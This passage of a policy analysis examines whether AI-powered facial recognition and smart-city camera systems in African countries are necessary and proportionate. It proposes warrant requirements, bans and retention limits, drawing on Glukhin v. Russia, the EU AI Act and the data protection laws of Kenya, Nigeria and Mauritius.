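The necessity requirement depends partly on whether the systems work. The researchers found "no compelling evidence" that smart surveillance had reduced terrorism or serious crime. Roberts, whom ADF Magazine quotes, also said that "in no country have we observed any effort to measure their effectiveness". Together, these statements mean that nobody knows whether the systems work. If no government measures the effect, there would be no compelling evidence even for a system that had cut robberies by a fifth. Showing that the systems have no effect would require a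 study that could have detected one and did not.

The researchers searched court records and found few prosecutions based on footage. If the cameras regularly caught robbers, more footage should have reached court in the five to ten years the systems have been in place. However, a camera that deters a thief produces no trial, and a recording that leads detectives to a witness may never appear in the court file. The finding is decent evidence that footage seldom helps convict anyone in these countries, but it provides very little evidence about deterrence.

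National crime trends are even less useful. In Nigeria, critics such as former presidential candidate Peter Obi point to continuing kidnappings despite the state's ability to track criminals. According to ITWeb Africa's *Nigeria leads Africa in $470m AI surveillance spend*, the country's smart cameras are in major urban centres. The cameras could therefore reduce theft in Lagos while kidnappings increased on rural roads, and the national figures would hide the improvement.

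Better studies exist for ordinary CCTV, mostly from Britain and the United States. A 2019 systematic review by Piza, Welsh, Farrington and Thomas pooled 76 evaluations that compared crime before and after installation, in areas with cameras and in similar areas without them. Crime fell by about 13% in the camera areas relative to the comparison areas. The effect was largest in car parks, and the review found no significant effect on violent crime.

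This makes it likely that cameras sometimes reduce crime, but it does little to support the governments' case. The governments justify their systems as a response to terrorism and serious violence, where the review offers the least evidence that cameras work. Most of the cameras it covered also lacked facial recognition. If ordinary CCTV prevents 13% of crimes, a government that adds facial recognition has to show that it prevents more, because otherwise ordinary cameras are a less restrictive way to achieve the same result. No African study has tested whether facial recognition prevents more crime than ordinary cameras.

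Vendors have made much larger claims. Huawei advertised a 46% fall in crime between 2014 and 2015 in the parts of Kenya its system covered. Comparing two years in the same place cannot separate the effect of the cameras from the effects of extra patrols, changes in how the police record crime, or a return to normal after a bad year. The fall would be stronger evidence if Huawei had shown that similar districts without cameras saw no such drop. Governments could make that comparison cheaply by randomly choosing which districts receive cameras first.

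Mutuma reasons that African economies can develop only in a safe environment, and concludes that the benefits of AI surveillance outweigh the drawbacks if governments address the concerns about data and transparency. The African Commission's AI study mentions that better surveillance could help the police arrest the right person and so reduce arbitrary detention. Both effects are plausible, but neither work measures how often they occur in African cities. The Commission's study also warns that biased algorithms may direct the police at particular communities.

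In law, the lack of measurement counts against the governments, because Principle 9 allows a state to limit a right only if the limit meets the conditions. The state therefore has to justify the cameras, and critics don't have to prove them useless. A judge could rule against a government that had run a system for ten years without checking whether it reduced crime, even if nobody knows whether it did.

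### Whether the scale fits the threat

The researchers also argue that the systems are too large for the threats they are meant to address. Their main examples are Zambia and Senegal, which according to the launch text have "no terrorist threat or serious crime challenges". That is too strong, since every country has some serious crime, and Senegal borders Mali, where jihadist groups are active. In his interview with CIVICUS in April, Wakabi said only that the two countries had "relatively low" terrorism threats. This is easier to defend, but a government could still say that it is preparing for a future attack.

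Biometric Update reports that the scale of surveillance far exceeds the actual or perceived threat "in many cases", while Wakabi said in an interview that this was true of all the countries studied. The camera counts suggest that the narrower claim is right. Mauritius, which is peaceful, has one smart camera for every 300 of its roughly 1.26 million people. Nigeria has one for every 23,000 of its roughly 230 million, and it faces a long jihadist insurgency and mass kidnappings. On numbers alone, the argument that surveillance is excessive is strong for Mauritius and weak for Nigeria. However, Nigeria's cameras are concentrated in cities, and even a small network can do harm if it is in the wrong district.

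### A search for one suspect and a scan of everyone

Roberts accepts that digital surveillance of terrorists and "the most serious criminals" can be in the public interest, but he objects to thousands of cameras watching people whom nobody suspects of a crime.

In the first case, the police are looking for a named murder suspect. A statute allows facial recognition for such crimes, and a judge approves a search of 20 railway stations for three days. If 50,000 people a day pass through each station, the software compares three million faces with the suspect's photograph. At the illustrative rate of one false match per million comparisons, it would produce about three false alerts, which an officer could check before anyone stopped a passenger. The software deletes every face that doesn't match. The search is legal, necessary if ordinary detective work has failed, and proportionate because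 the harm is small compared with the chance of catching a murderer.

In the second case, a city of one million people identifies everyone all the time and logs where they go. If each person passes five cameras a day, the log grows by five million sightings a day, or about 1.8 billion a year. If the police have 1,000 suspects who move around as much as everyone else, 999 of every 1,000 entries are of people the police do not suspect. A statute could make this legal, but the government would still have to show why searching for named suspects is not enough, and why the benefit justifies a record of everybody's movements that a later government could use to find its opponents.

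Permanently identifying everyone would probably fail the necessity test, even if a judge accepted that it solves some crimes, because a less restrictive method would meet much of the same need. The best argument for the log is that the police often don't know in advance whom they will need to find. After a bombing, they may want to know who walked past the spot a week before, which they can't learn by searching for a named suspect. But the city could store footage briefly without identifying anyone, and detectives could then run recognition only on the relevant hour and street.

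Roberts's distinction is hard to apply because the search for the murderer also scans everybody. The two cases may use identical cameras and differ only in what the system keeps, how many people it can identify and who has to approve the search. A government that buys a citywide network to look for terrorists therefore has most of what it needs for permanent scanning. People who accept the first use have to rely on rules to prevent the second, while those who expect the rules to fail can argue that the network should not exist.

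### *Glukhin v. Russia*

The European Court of Human Rights' *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023) was the first ruling by an international court on facial recognition and human rights. The case began on 23 August 2019, when Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure in support of another activist. The Ukrainian Judiciary's *In the case of GLUKHIN v. russia (no. 11519/20), the ECtHR assessed* (2023) names the activist as Mr Kotov. The police found pictures of the protest on a public Telegram channel while routinely monitoring the internet.

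According to *Glukhin v. Russia*, an Estonian human rights guide from inimoigustegiid.ee, Glukhin said the police then used facial recognition to identify him from screenshots and collected recordings from the stations he had passed through. He said they used live facial recognition several days later to locate and arrest him. The Court's press release, *Use of facial-recognition technology breached rights of Moscow underground protestor* (2023), states as fact that facial recognition was used to identify and locate him. A case note, *Glukhin v. Russia*, explains that his offence was failing to notify the authorities of a solo demonstration.

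The European Court of Human Rights held unanimously that Russia had violated the applicant's rights to private life and to freedom of expression. Russia had since left the European Convention on Human Rights, but the Court still had jurisdiction because the events happened before it left. The Court found that the interference met no "pressing social need" and that using facial recognition against peaceful protesters could have a chilling effect. It required detailed rules and strong safeguards against abuse for facial recognition, and even stronger safeguards for live use.

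This case resembles the search for the murderer more than the scan of the whole city, because the police were looking for one man and knew what he had done. The technology also worked. Russia still lost because the protest was peaceful and, according to Digital Watch's *ECtHR ruled that intrusive facial recognition technology violates freedom of expression*, posed no threat to public safety. So a narrow search is not enough if the offence is trivial. Proof that the African systems find people reliably would not justify them either if the people they find are peaceful protesters.

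Cocito (2024) reads the judgment in *Glukhin v. Russia* as treating facial recognition as highly intrusive but compatible with fundamental rights in principle. On this reading, blanket use by the police to identify protesters violates those rights unless detailed rules and adequate safeguards exist. Opponents of the technology worry that a well-drafted statute might therefore make even blanket use permissible. The campaign group ARTICLE 19 instead wants a halt to the development and deployment of biometric technologies. Much of this disagreement is about whether the police would obey the rules. The six-country review gives some reason to doubt that they would in Africa, at least until someone is prosecuted for breaking them.

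European judgments can influence African courts but do not bind them. The African Commission's AI study cites several, including rulings on lethal force and free expression, to support its reading of African rights. An African claimant relying on *Glukhin* would first need comparable facts. Glukhin could point to a date, a train journey and an arrest, but the public accounts from Uganda and Zimbabwe do not yet name anyone the police found using a camera.

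## A specific law with defined uses and a judge's approval

The judges in *Glukhin* wanted detailed rules and strong safeguards for facial recognition. The IDS report similarly proposes a law on public-space surveillance that would define permitted uses. According to Biometric Update, "certain kinds of monitoring" would also need a judge's approval. Whether such a law would protect anyone depends on how its drafters define those uses and kinds of monitoring.

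### What the law would contain

The law first has to define what it covers. A definition based on equipment is risky, because police can turn an ordinary camera network into an identification system by installing new software. Ireland's Garda Síochána (Recording Devices) Act 2023, which governs the national police, covers any device or system that can make a reproducible record of images or sound. INCLO, an international network of civil liberties groups, says in its *Written Submission for Thematic Report by United Nations Special Rapporteur* (2025) that its Irish member objected to this definition as too broad. The Irish group wanted the police to publish a list of approved devices two months before introducing them, but its amendment failed. Garda Síochána's *Code of Practice for Public CCTV* defines CCTV to include "any system for processing the images", which the police could read as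 covering facial recognition. An African statute could avoid the problem by setting a separate rule for each function, such as recording a street, reading plates or matching faces.

The next element is a list of permitted uses, which France has for public cameras. According to Service-Public's *Surveillance cameras on public roads and in places open to the public* (2024), a government information page, public authorities may install cameras to protect public buildings, safeguard defence facilities and regulate traffic, among other purposes. If the law forbids every use that is not on the list, a person who challenges a search only has to show that it served no listed purpose, and doesn't have to prove that the police had a political motive.

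Listing the permitted purposes works only if they are narrow. "Fighting crime" would cover littering, and "public order" would cover most demonstrations. The Irish Act includes public order among its purposes, and a proposal to require reasonable grounds to believe there was a significant threat also failed. A safer list would name each serious offence, add searches for missing people and stolen vehicles, and expressly bar police from identifying people because they attended a protest.

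The law also has to name who may operate the system. People with access to a control room may include police officers, telecommunications company staff and the vendor's engineers, who need to repair the system but not to look anyone up. The law could reserve searches for trained officers of one agency, require a personal login for each officer and make an unauthorised search a criminal offence.

### What existing laws cover

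General laws can leave the permitted uses of AI surveillance undefined. Kenya's constitution protects privacy in Article 31 and the right to demonstrate in Article 37, but neither article specifies when a control room officer may run a face search. People can sue under either article, but usually only after the police have acted. Kenya's intelligence, police and counter-terrorism statutes give broad powers to intercept communications or carry out covert surveillance. INCLO notes that these statutes provide for judicial authorisation but lack independent review, and that no Kenyan legislation specifically regulates facial recognition or AI-based analysis.

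Nigeria has a similar gap. Section 37 of its constitution protects the privacy of citizens, their homes, correspondence and telephone conversations. The communications regulator's 2019 rules on interception generally require a judge's warrant, and an agency that starts without one in an emergency must apply within 48 hours. These rules were not designed for street cameras. An officer may therefore need a warrant to listen to a suspect's calls but have no comparable procedure to follow before searching camera footage across Lagos for the suspect's face.

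Rwanda Today's *Should public worry about privacy of data?* reports that Dan Munyuza, then Rwanda's police chief, called the camera networks a presidential directive and said that some cameras read number plates and send them to police headquarters in real time. Rwanda's 2016 communications law is much more precise, but it deals with suspending communications services, and its appeal process doesn't help people filmed by the cameras. According to the Global Network Initiative (2017), the minister can have a service suspended in the interest of public safety or national security, and anyone aggrieved can appeal to the regulator and then to a court.

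Mauritius has the most relevant police rule. Ana Brian Nougrères (2025), the United Nations special rapporteur on privacy, points in *زيارة إلى موريشيوس* ("Visit to Mauritius") to section 18(2) of the Police Act, under which no officer may "trail any individual" because of political activity or lawful protest. This is close to the ban on tracking protesters that critics of the cameras want, but it is hard to apply to software. A system that logs every number plate isn't trailing a particular person or recording anyone because of their politics. If the police later search the log for an activist's car, they can argue that they are consulting records, not following anyone. The word "lawful" may also exclude a march whose organisers failed to give notice.

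The Mauritian data protection authority has also issued a code of practice for the officers who run the country's Safe City system. The code, the Police Act and the data protection act all apply to the system to some extent, so an opinion column in L'Express, a Mauritian newspaper, exaggerates when it describes the system as operating outside any legal framework and "totally unconstrained". But Brian Nougrères, who praised the country's data protection law as one of the most robust, concluded that facial recognition there needed further assessment and a clear legal framework.

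Algeria has binding rules on cameras, although they mainly restrict private owners. Bachouche explains in *Security Services Investigate the Legality of Surveillance Cameras Usage* that shops and companies need a licence under Executive Decree 16-61, which amended a 2009 decree on sensitive equipment. Owners must install cameras where people can see them, and nobody, including the security services, may extract a clip without permission from the regional prosecutor's office. Among the camera rules of these five countries, this is the closest to requiring prior authorisation by a judge. However, a prosecutor brings cases for the state and is not an independent judge. Bachouche also describes the rule in connection with private cameras, so it may not apply to the police's own cameras.

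On 4 March 2026, eight days before the IDS report came out, Algeria's data protection authority added rules for cameras in workplaces. According to Echorouk, an Algerian newspaper, the rules allow recordings to be used only to secure people and property at work. The trade site AlgeriaTech reports that some installations need prior authorisation from the provincial governor, but that the services of the defence and interior ministries, which include the police, are exempt.

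### Which countries are the exceptions

Biometric Update does not name any exception to the finding that "almost all" of the 11 countries lack dedicated legislation. Algeria is the most likely exception, because its decree is binding and deals specifically with camera systems. Mauritius is the next most likely, but only if a code of practice counts as legislation, which it normally wouldn't.

If "dedicated legislation" means a statute that sets out when the police may use facial recognition in public, neither country has it, and there is no sign that any of the other nine does. Wakabi told CIVICUS that none of the 11 has a legal framework that can balance security and rights. His statement fits both readings, because a country can have a camera law that does nothing to restrain its police.

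### Which uses need a judge

Judges usually decide whether the police have good reason to intrude on a particular person. There is no such reason to assess when a camera simply records a street, but a judge's review can be useful when the police want to identify, search for or follow someone. The table applies this distinction to the main functions of a smart city system.

| Function | Suitable control | Reason |
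|---|---|---|
| Recording a street without identifying anyone | Rules in the statute on places and purposes | The camera films everyone, so no individual case exists for a judge to consider. |
| Checking plates against a list of stolen cars | Rules in the statute | The system can discard plates that don't match at once. |
| Searching stored plate records for one car | Warrant | The results can show where the driver lives, works and worships. |
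| Matching live faces against a watchlist | Warrant for each person on the list, with places and dates | The software scans every passer-by to find the person. |
| Searching stored footage for one face | Warrant, with a fast procedure after a serious crime | Police can use the search to find protesters long after a march. |
| Following one person from camera to camera | Warrant, except in immediate pursuit after a crime | The effect is the same as having an officer follow the person. |
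| Identifying everyone in a crowd | Prohibition | The police cannot have grounds to suspect each person. |

If every person on a live watchlist needs a warrant, the courts' workload also limits the length of the list. Suppose a warrant lasts 30 days and a judge spends half an hour on each application. A list of 1,000 people would require about 12,000 decisions a year, or 6,000 hours, which is roughly four judges working full time. A list of 100,000 would take about 400 judges. The police would have to keep the list to people they badly need to find. Overworked judges might approve applications without reading them, so the statute should probably also set a maximum length for the list.

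Even a well-founded warrant for one person can affect everyone at a demonstration because, as INCLO points out, the software may process all their faces. The judge should therefore consider the place separately from the suspect, and should refuse the scan if the police could just as easily arrest the suspect at home the next morning.

### How an application would work

Suppose detectives are looking for a man they suspect of robbing a bank at gunpoint, and a witness has seen him at a bus station. A senior officer from outside the investigation would first check the request, so that a control room operator could not start a search alone. The application would state the offence, the evidence against the man, the source of his photograph, the cameras and hours requested, and why ordinary methods such as watching his home had failed. The judge might allow live matching at the station for seven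 days. To get another week, the detectives would have to explain what the first had produced and why a second was likely to do better.

Because the suspect cannot know about the application, the judge hears only the police. A statute could reduce this imbalance by funding an independent lawyer to argue against the more intrusive requests. The police could also tell the suspect about the search once doing so could no longer harm the investigation, as the African Commission's Declaration already requires for targeted surveillance of communications.

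Emergencies need a faster route, because a kidnapped child could die while the police wait overnight for a judge. A common solution is to let a senior officer start the search and apply to a judge within a day or two. If the judge refuses, the police stop and delete what they have collected.

Mauritius shows how such an exception can become routine. Under section 14 of its Police Act, an officer of at least the rank of Assistant Superintendent can issue a search warrant without a magistrate if the matter is urgent. Brian Nougrères was concerned that the police might routinely claim urgency in drug cases, because they then need only a superior's approval. The Criminal Investigation Division also told her that it had never had to ask a court for permission to intercept communications, and that it routinely got into phones and tablets by asking their owners. This may mean that the division rarely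 needs interception, but it also suggests that police will avoid judges when an easier route is available. With cameras, they would not even need an owner's consent. A camera law should therefore require a judge to review every emergency search afterwards, including those that found nothing.

### The European Union's rules

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act is the best-known law to combine a list of uses with prior approval. According to a student blog at the University of Glasgow, the Act allows facial recognition in public spaces only in serious cases and requires an independent authority to approve each use beforehand, though the Act's text is more complicated than this summary.

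Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of the Act has prohibited police from using live biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces, except for three purposes. Police may use it to search for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may use it to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack. They may also use it to find suspects in crimes on a fixed list, which includes murder, rape and armed robbery, if the crime carries a maximum sentence of at least four years in the country concerned.

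Even for these purposes, the use remains prohibited unless the member state has passed a national law that allows it. Police then need approval from a judge or an independent administrative authority whose decision is binding. The approval must limit the time, the area and the people sought. In an urgent case, police can begin without approval but must apply for it within 24 hours. If the judge or authority refuses, they must stop at once and delete the data and results.

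This European default would suit the 11 countries, where police are now free to experiment if the government passes no law. If police could not use live recognition until parliament had acted, a government that wanted the technology would have a reason to legislate.

The Act is weaker on searches of stored footage, which is how police are likely to identify protesters after a march. It classifies software for such searches as high-risk and requires approval from a judge or administrative authority within 48 hours. However, police need no approval for the initial identification of a possible suspect from facts directly linked to an offence. The Act also does not limit these searches to the list of serious crimes. In a country where an unregistered march is an offence, police following the same rule could search for everyone who took part. These provisions also take effect later. They belong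 to the rules on high-risk systems, which were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing those rules until as late as December 2027.

The Act does not apply to systems that states use exclusively for national security. That exemption would be particularly dangerous in an African version, because intelligence services may be the agencies most interested in the opposition. A broad exception could also defeat a prohibition in Brazil. INCLO reports that a bill approved by the Brazilian Senate in December 2024 treats certain AI systems as an excessive risk but allows real-time biometric identification in public spaces for public safety. Police normally give public safety as their reason for using the technology, so little of the prohibition would remain.

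### Jili's objection

Bulelani Jili doubts that legislation would help and, according to CMS, argues that it could be dangerous, because governments often legitimise surveillance through laws that criminalise ordinary citizens. For example, one law could make criticism of the government an offence while another allows the police to use cameras to find offenders. A judge who approved a search for a critic would then be applying both laws correctly, and the government could show the warrant to anyone who complained.

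Egypt already has laws of the first kind. INCLO describes a telecommunications law that makes it a crime to deliberately cause a nuisance on social media, and a public prosecution unit that monitors online offences in real time. As prosecutors brought more charges under such laws, they began to target social media users with no public role. If Egypt passed a camera law that allowed facial recognition for any criminal offence, the police could lawfully use the technology to find these people.

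The problem also occurs outside dictatorships. Mauritius amended its communications law in 2018 to cover posts that cause or are likely to cause "annoyance", among other things. According to Brian Nougrères, prosecutors no longer had to prove intent to harm, and the maximum sentence rose from five years to ten. A drafter who copied the European four-year threshold but left out the list of crimes would therefore allow a live face search for someone whose post was likely to cause annoyance.

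Jili's objection also implies that a weak law can be worse than none, and a Kenyan case supports this. *The Rise of Chinese Surveillance Technology in Africa*, part of a series Jili wrote for the American privacy organisation EPIC, reports that a Kenyan court paused the national digital identity scheme, Huduma Namba, partly because no practical legislation guaranteed the security of the biometric data. The government appealed and asked for a clearer outline of the framework it would need. If a short, permissive statute had met the court's demand, the scheme's opponents would have lost their best argument, the absence of a law, and gained little protection.

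However, the court also wanted a way to ensure that the scheme would not exclude marginalised groups, and it ordered an assessment of its effects on data protection. A law that merely authorised the scheme would not have met those demands. The case therefore supports legislation with strict requirements as much as Jili's warning about legislation in general.

Governments in the 11 countries agreed to pay about $2 billion for these camera systems without waiting for dedicated laws, and Rwanda's police cited a presidential directive. The governments evidently did not need a statute to make the purchases acceptable. Waiting for them to feel a lack of legitimacy has not worked, and it would be optimistic to expect courts in all 11 countries to do what the Kenyan court did.

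Courts can also reject surveillance and censorship laws that parliaments have passed. In January 2023, Uganda's Constitutional Court struck down the offence of "offensive communication" in the Computer Misuse Act because it was too vague, although parliament had added new offences for online speech only months before. L'Express reports that Mauritius erased a database with the fingerprints of more than 900,000 people after court judgments in 2015. Governments can still continue surveillance by other means, as Mauritius did when it began its Safe City camera project only two years after those judgments.

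France's experience is a warning that surveillance can also grow slowly under a law. *Avis sur la surveillance de l'espace public* (2024), an opinion from the national human rights commission (CNCDH), describes the algorithmic cameras planned for the 2024 Olympics as a new stage in a build-up of surveillance that began with a 1995 law. But legal permission may not have caused all of that growth. In England and Wales, facial recognition cameras were already running when the government began consulting on rules for them in December 2025, according to the University of Glasgow blog.

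In 2022, when Jili was a doctoral student at Harvard, he argued in the journal *Nature* that surveillance technology did great harm without appropriate legislation. He wanted meticulous checks and balances to prevent political repression, according to Biometric Update's *Researcher cautions African govts against biometric surveillance without proper legislation*. This position is compatible with his later warning about the danger of legislation if that warning is about laws that mainly give the police permission to use the technology.

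Comparing a bill with what the police already do is one way to test for this. If the bill would make some of their current searches illegal, it is probably worth having even if the courts enforce it unevenly. If it only adds new powers, Jili is right and opponents should try to stop it. Algeria's licensing rules are a mixed case. They protect shoppers from hidden cameras, but Bachouche reports that the licensing drive was also expected to produce an inventory of private cameras to help the security services investigate crimes.

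### Bans and moratoriums

A ban on facial recognition may be better where a government would write a bad law or ignore a good one. A ban lasts until someone repeals it, while a moratorium suspends use until a set date or until the government meets a condition. In an October 2023 opinion piece for the Institute of Development Studies, Tony Roberts proposed something between the two, a ban on facial recognition until adequate measures are in place to protect human rights.

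Roberts's two reasons were that the software makes more mistakes with people who have black or brown skin and that it can be used for political repression. He wrote that Huawei's facial recognition had been used to target hundreds of supporters of the Ugandan opposition politician Bobi Wine (Robert Kyagulanyi) for arrest, though the piece gives no details of individual cases. He also cautioned against the technology until regulation is adequate "or" it no longer discriminates by skin colour. Taken literally, this wording means that removing the bias would be enough to end the ban, even without adequate regulation. That would not prevent political repression and might make it worse, because software that recognises black faces more accurately would also identify Wine's supporters more reliably.

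The 2026 recommendations are milder. Biometric Update's summary of them contains no ban, and Wakabi asked in April for restrictions on facial recognition. But according to Biometric Update, the report recommends that governments, including those still planning such systems, put specific laws in place first. For a country that has bought nothing yet, this amounts to a moratorium. The 11 countries already have cameras, so the advice would mean little there unless the police switched off facial recognition until those laws were in place.

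Morocco's data protection commission announced a moratorium on facial recognition by public and private bodies, citing concerns about privacy and human rights, and called for longer consultations. The moratorium lapsed, and in August 2022 Morocco began seeking bids for facial recognition at Rabat-Salé airport. A government can wait for a moratorium with an end date to expire. If the moratorium ended only when parliament passed a law defining permitted uses and requiring a judge's approval, lifting it would at least take a public decision, although a government with a loyal majority could still pass a permissive law.

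A ban is easier to check than a warrant rule, which is an advantage where courts are weak. An inspector mainly has to find out whether recognition software is installed and running, rather than examine individual searches and the reasons for them. San Francisco, which in 2019 became the first American city to ban facial recognition surveillance in public spaces, did not have to decide which searches were justified. However, a ban prevents police from using the technology even to look for a kidnapped child, and a ban limited to faces would still let them follow people by number plate or phone.

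For the 11 countries, the most workable version is probably a conditional ban on recognition that leaves the cameras in place. Police could still watch streets and hand footage to detectives, so governments would not have to write off the equipment they are paying for. Governments would more readily agree to switch off one function than to take down thousands of cameras, but with the equipment still in place, a government could later switch that function back on.

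## Retention limits and control over the data

If facial recognition is banned but cameras keep running, the police still collect footage. A later government could lift the ban and run the software on any footage the police have kept. People's protection therefore depends partly on how soon recordings are deleted and who else has copies.

### Data protection, retention and sovereignty

Data protection law applies to almost anyone who handles information about identifiable people, from hospitals to police forces. It governs why they may collect the information, how accurate and secure it must be, and what those people can demand.

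A retention limit is a legal maximum on how long recorded data may be kept. Data protection acts often require deletion only when the data are no longer necessary, which largely leaves the timing to whoever holds them. With a fixed limit, such as 30 days, an inspector can check whether the data were deleted on time.

Data sovereignty is a state's legal and practical control over data gathered on its territory, including data held by foreign suppliers. In *The new meaning of digital sovereignty in Africa*, Whitehead (2026) writes that African debates about it have often centred on where data is stored, how it crosses borders and who has authority over it.

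A government can achieve one of these protections without the others. If police permanently stored every face they filmed on a secure server in their own capital, the state would have full sovereignty over the data, but there would be no retention limit. The table shows what each protection would do for the main types of data in a smart city system.

| Data | Data protection | Retention limit | Data sovereignty |
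|---|---|---|---|
| Face images | Police use the images only for the purpose for which they recorded them. | Video disappears after a short fixed period. | The supplier cannot copy footage abroad for repairs or to train software. |
| Face templates | The law treats templates as sensitive, because nobody can replace a leaked face. | The software at once deletes templates that match nobody on a watchlist. | The government alone holds the encryption keys. |
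| Plate logs | The log counts as personal data, because a plate leads to an owner. | The software at once deletes plates that match no wanted vehicle. | Foreign agencies cannot trace the movements of officials or dissidents. |
| Watchlists | Entries must be accurate, and a wrongly listed person can have them corrected. | Each entry expires unless someone justifies renewing it. | Foreign agencies cannot see whom the government suspects. |

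Watchlists need their own expiry rule because a wrong or politically motivated entry keeps producing alerts however quickly the footage disappears.

Cost already limits how long police keep video, but it barely limits how long they can keep logs of sightings. A camera that sends four megabits a second produces about 43 gigabytes a day, so 2,000 cameras, Kenya's reported number, would produce about 2,600 terabytes in 30 days. A log of five million sightings a day, as in the earlier example of a city of one million, would need only about 180 gigabytes a year at 100 bytes per sighting, which fits on a memory card. Police could truthfully say they delete all footage after a month and still have a permanent record of where everyone went. A retention limit therefore has to explicitly cover logs and templates as well as video.

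### What police could learn about one protester

In a hypothetical case, a teacher joins a march against the government on a Saturday. Cameras record her face or her car about ten times a day, and the software logs each sighting. The following Tuesday, police identify her from a photograph and search the system for her.

| Data kept for | Sightings available | What police could reconstruct |
|---|---|---|
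| 24 hours | About 10 | Where she has been since Monday, but nothing about the march |
| 30 days | About 300 | Her route to the march and home again, where she works and worships, and whom she met in the four weeks before |
| Indefinitely, after three years of operation | About 11,000 | All of the above, along with earlier marches, former addresses and how her habits and friendships have changed |

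The 30-day rule also exposes other people. If the same four cars were parked outside the same house as the teacher's on each of the four Thursdays before the march, police have a list of probable organisers, some of whom may never have gone to it. With indefinite storage, the government can still search the teacher's past for something embarrassing if she stands for parliament ten years later.

The 24-hour limit protected her only because the police were slow. If they had identified her on Saturday evening, they would have had the whole day's data. They could also have exported the footage of the march that night, before the system deleted it, and searched the copy later. The limit would be easy to evade if it applied to the main server but not to exports and backups.

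Police need a way to save evidence, so the law should say who can stop the deletion and for how long. Mauritius's *Data Protection Act* (2017) contains a usable model, although it is meant for the data protection commissioner's investigations. The commissioner can ask a judge for an order to preserve data that someone might lose or alter. The order lasts at most 90 days unless the judge extends it. A camera law could similarly let police save footage of a named offence, but not of a march in general, and require a judge's approval to keep it longer.

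Very short limits can erase evidence before anyone looks for it, such as footage of a burglary that a family discovers after two weeks' holiday. Countries set very different limits. France generally allows a month for public camera footage. British police keep number plate records for a year, while police in the American state of New Hampshire must delete them within three minutes if the plate matches nothing.

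Keeping video for a month and deleting unmatched faces and plates immediately would probably preserve most of what detectives need. Police could still recreate the deleted records by running recognition software on the stored video, so a warrant requirement for searching it would remain necessary. The government could also publicly commit to these limits before it buys anything. In Oakland, California, city departments that plan to use new surveillance technology must report what data it collects, how long they will keep the data and who will have access, according to the Edgelands Institute (2024).

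### Data protection acts and their exemptions

Data protection acts distinguish the controller, which decides why and how to use the data, from the processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. In a smart city system, the police are normally the controller, and a vendor that runs the servers is a processor. According to Biometric Update's summary, the IDS proposal would limit retention only by technology providers. The acts of Kenya, Nigeria and Mauritius bind both controllers and processors, so on paper they cover the police as well. How far they apply in practice depends on their exemptions for security and policing.

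#### Kenya

Kenya's *Data Protection Act* (2019) classifies biometric data as sensitive. Its definition of biometric data lists fingerprints, retinal scans and earlobe geometry, but not faces. The list is only illustrative, and a face template clearly results from "specific technical processing" of a physical feature, so a court would probably include it. Unprocessed street video is less likely to qualify, but it is still personal data if someone can identify the people in it.

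Section 39 allows controllers and processors to keep data only as long as reasonably necessary for their purpose, unless another law authorises longer storage or it is "reasonably necessary for a lawful purpose". The second exception is nearly as broad as the rule. When the period ends, the holder may pseudonymise the data instead of deleting them. For a log of number plates, this could mean replacing each plate with a code, but a car parked outside the same house every night would still be easy to identify.

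Section 51 exempts processing that is necessary for national security or the public interest. Exempt bodies must still obey the four principles on lawful processing, minimal collection, data quality and security, as Chambers' *Data Protection & Privacy 2022* (2022), a guide for lawyers, also stresses. These principles do not include a limit on retention. The limit on reusing data for a new purpose may still apply, because the section on lawful processing includes it.

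Kenya's constitution lists the police among the national security organs, so they have a good argument that the exemption covers much of their work. Kenya's *Data Protection (General) Regulations* (2021) cover national security and public interest in separate provisions. A court could still find that a particular use was not "necessary", but the exemption nearly removes the limit on how long the police can keep data.

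#### Nigeria

Nigeria's Data Protection Act (2023) is better on both points. It names facial images in its definition of biometric data. It also treats political opinions and affiliations as sensitive, so a list of people at an opposition rally would be sensitive data even if it included no images of their faces.

Its exemption for criminal investigations and national security is also narrower than Kenya's. Police must still follow section 24, which bars them from keeping data longer than necessary or reusing them in ways incompatible with the original purpose. Section 63 gives the Act priority over inconsistent laws on personal data. On paper, using crime cameras to track peaceful protesters would therefore breach the Act.

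The exemption removes the special restrictions on sensitive data, the duty to assess risks beforehand and the duty to have a written agreement with a processor. These are the provisions most relevant to a foreign-built facial recognition system. The exemption also applies to any "competent authority", which the Act defines to include "any foreign government". Read literally, this would give a foreign police force investigating a crime the same exemption as Nigeria's own police.

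Nigeria's data protection commission can issue a guidance notice if exempt processing appears to violate the principles that still apply to it. Salau, in an article on online privacy, argues that the law must spell out the national security exemptions from the start. That seems right, because the retention rule sets no fixed period, and police who decide for themselves how long they need footage can usually find a reason to keep it.

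#### Mauritius

The Mauritian act has the strongest default. It expressly binds the state and counts facial images as biometric data even if they have not been technically processed. It also treats alleged offences as a special category of data, which would cover most police watchlists. Brian Nougrères explains that section 27 requires controllers to destroy data as soon as reasonably practicable once its purpose has lapsed. Exceptions for security and policing must be necessary and proportionate in a democratic society, and anyone who thinks an exception went too far can apply to a judge.

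Under section 44(4), data are exempt from any provision, including those described above, if the Prime Minister believes this is required for national security, defence or public security. A certificate signed by the Prime Minister is "conclusive evidence" that the exemption is needed, so a judge who doubts the need must still accept it. This is hard to reconcile with the Council of Europe's data protection convention, which Mauritius has ratified and which allows security exceptions only when they are necessary in a democratic society.

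The Mauritius act does not apply when ministries and public agencies exchange information on a "need-to-know basis", a less conspicuous gap that may matter more from day to day. These exchanges could include the records that police use to identify people from their faces. For instance, under the SIM card registration that ran until April 2024, telecommunications companies had to collect users' photographs, and Brian Nougrères reports that the communications regulator can access the database. If the regulator passed photographs to the police, the transfer might fall outside the act, although the act would apply to what the police then did with them.

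Kenya's exemption leaves police retention almost unregulated, Nigeria's leaves a vague rule in place, and the Mauritian act protects people well unless the Prime Minister intervenes. All three laws would improve if they set maximum retention periods for police camera footage that no exemption could remove. European Union law already requires member states to set time limits for deleting police data or reviewing the need to keep them.

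### The Malabo Convention

The African Union's 2014 Convention on Cyber Security and Personal Data Protection, usually called the Malabo Convention, came into force in June 2023, after the fifteenth ratification. By then Mauritius, Mozambique, Rwanda, Senegal and Zambia had ratified it. Algeria, Egypt, Kenya, Nigeria, Uganda and Zimbabwe had not, so it did not bind them.

A country can copy the convention into its own law without ratifying it. Salau writes that Nigeria passed its 2023 Act for this purpose. Nigerians can rely on the Act, but they cannot accuse their government of breaching the convention, because it has not ratified it.

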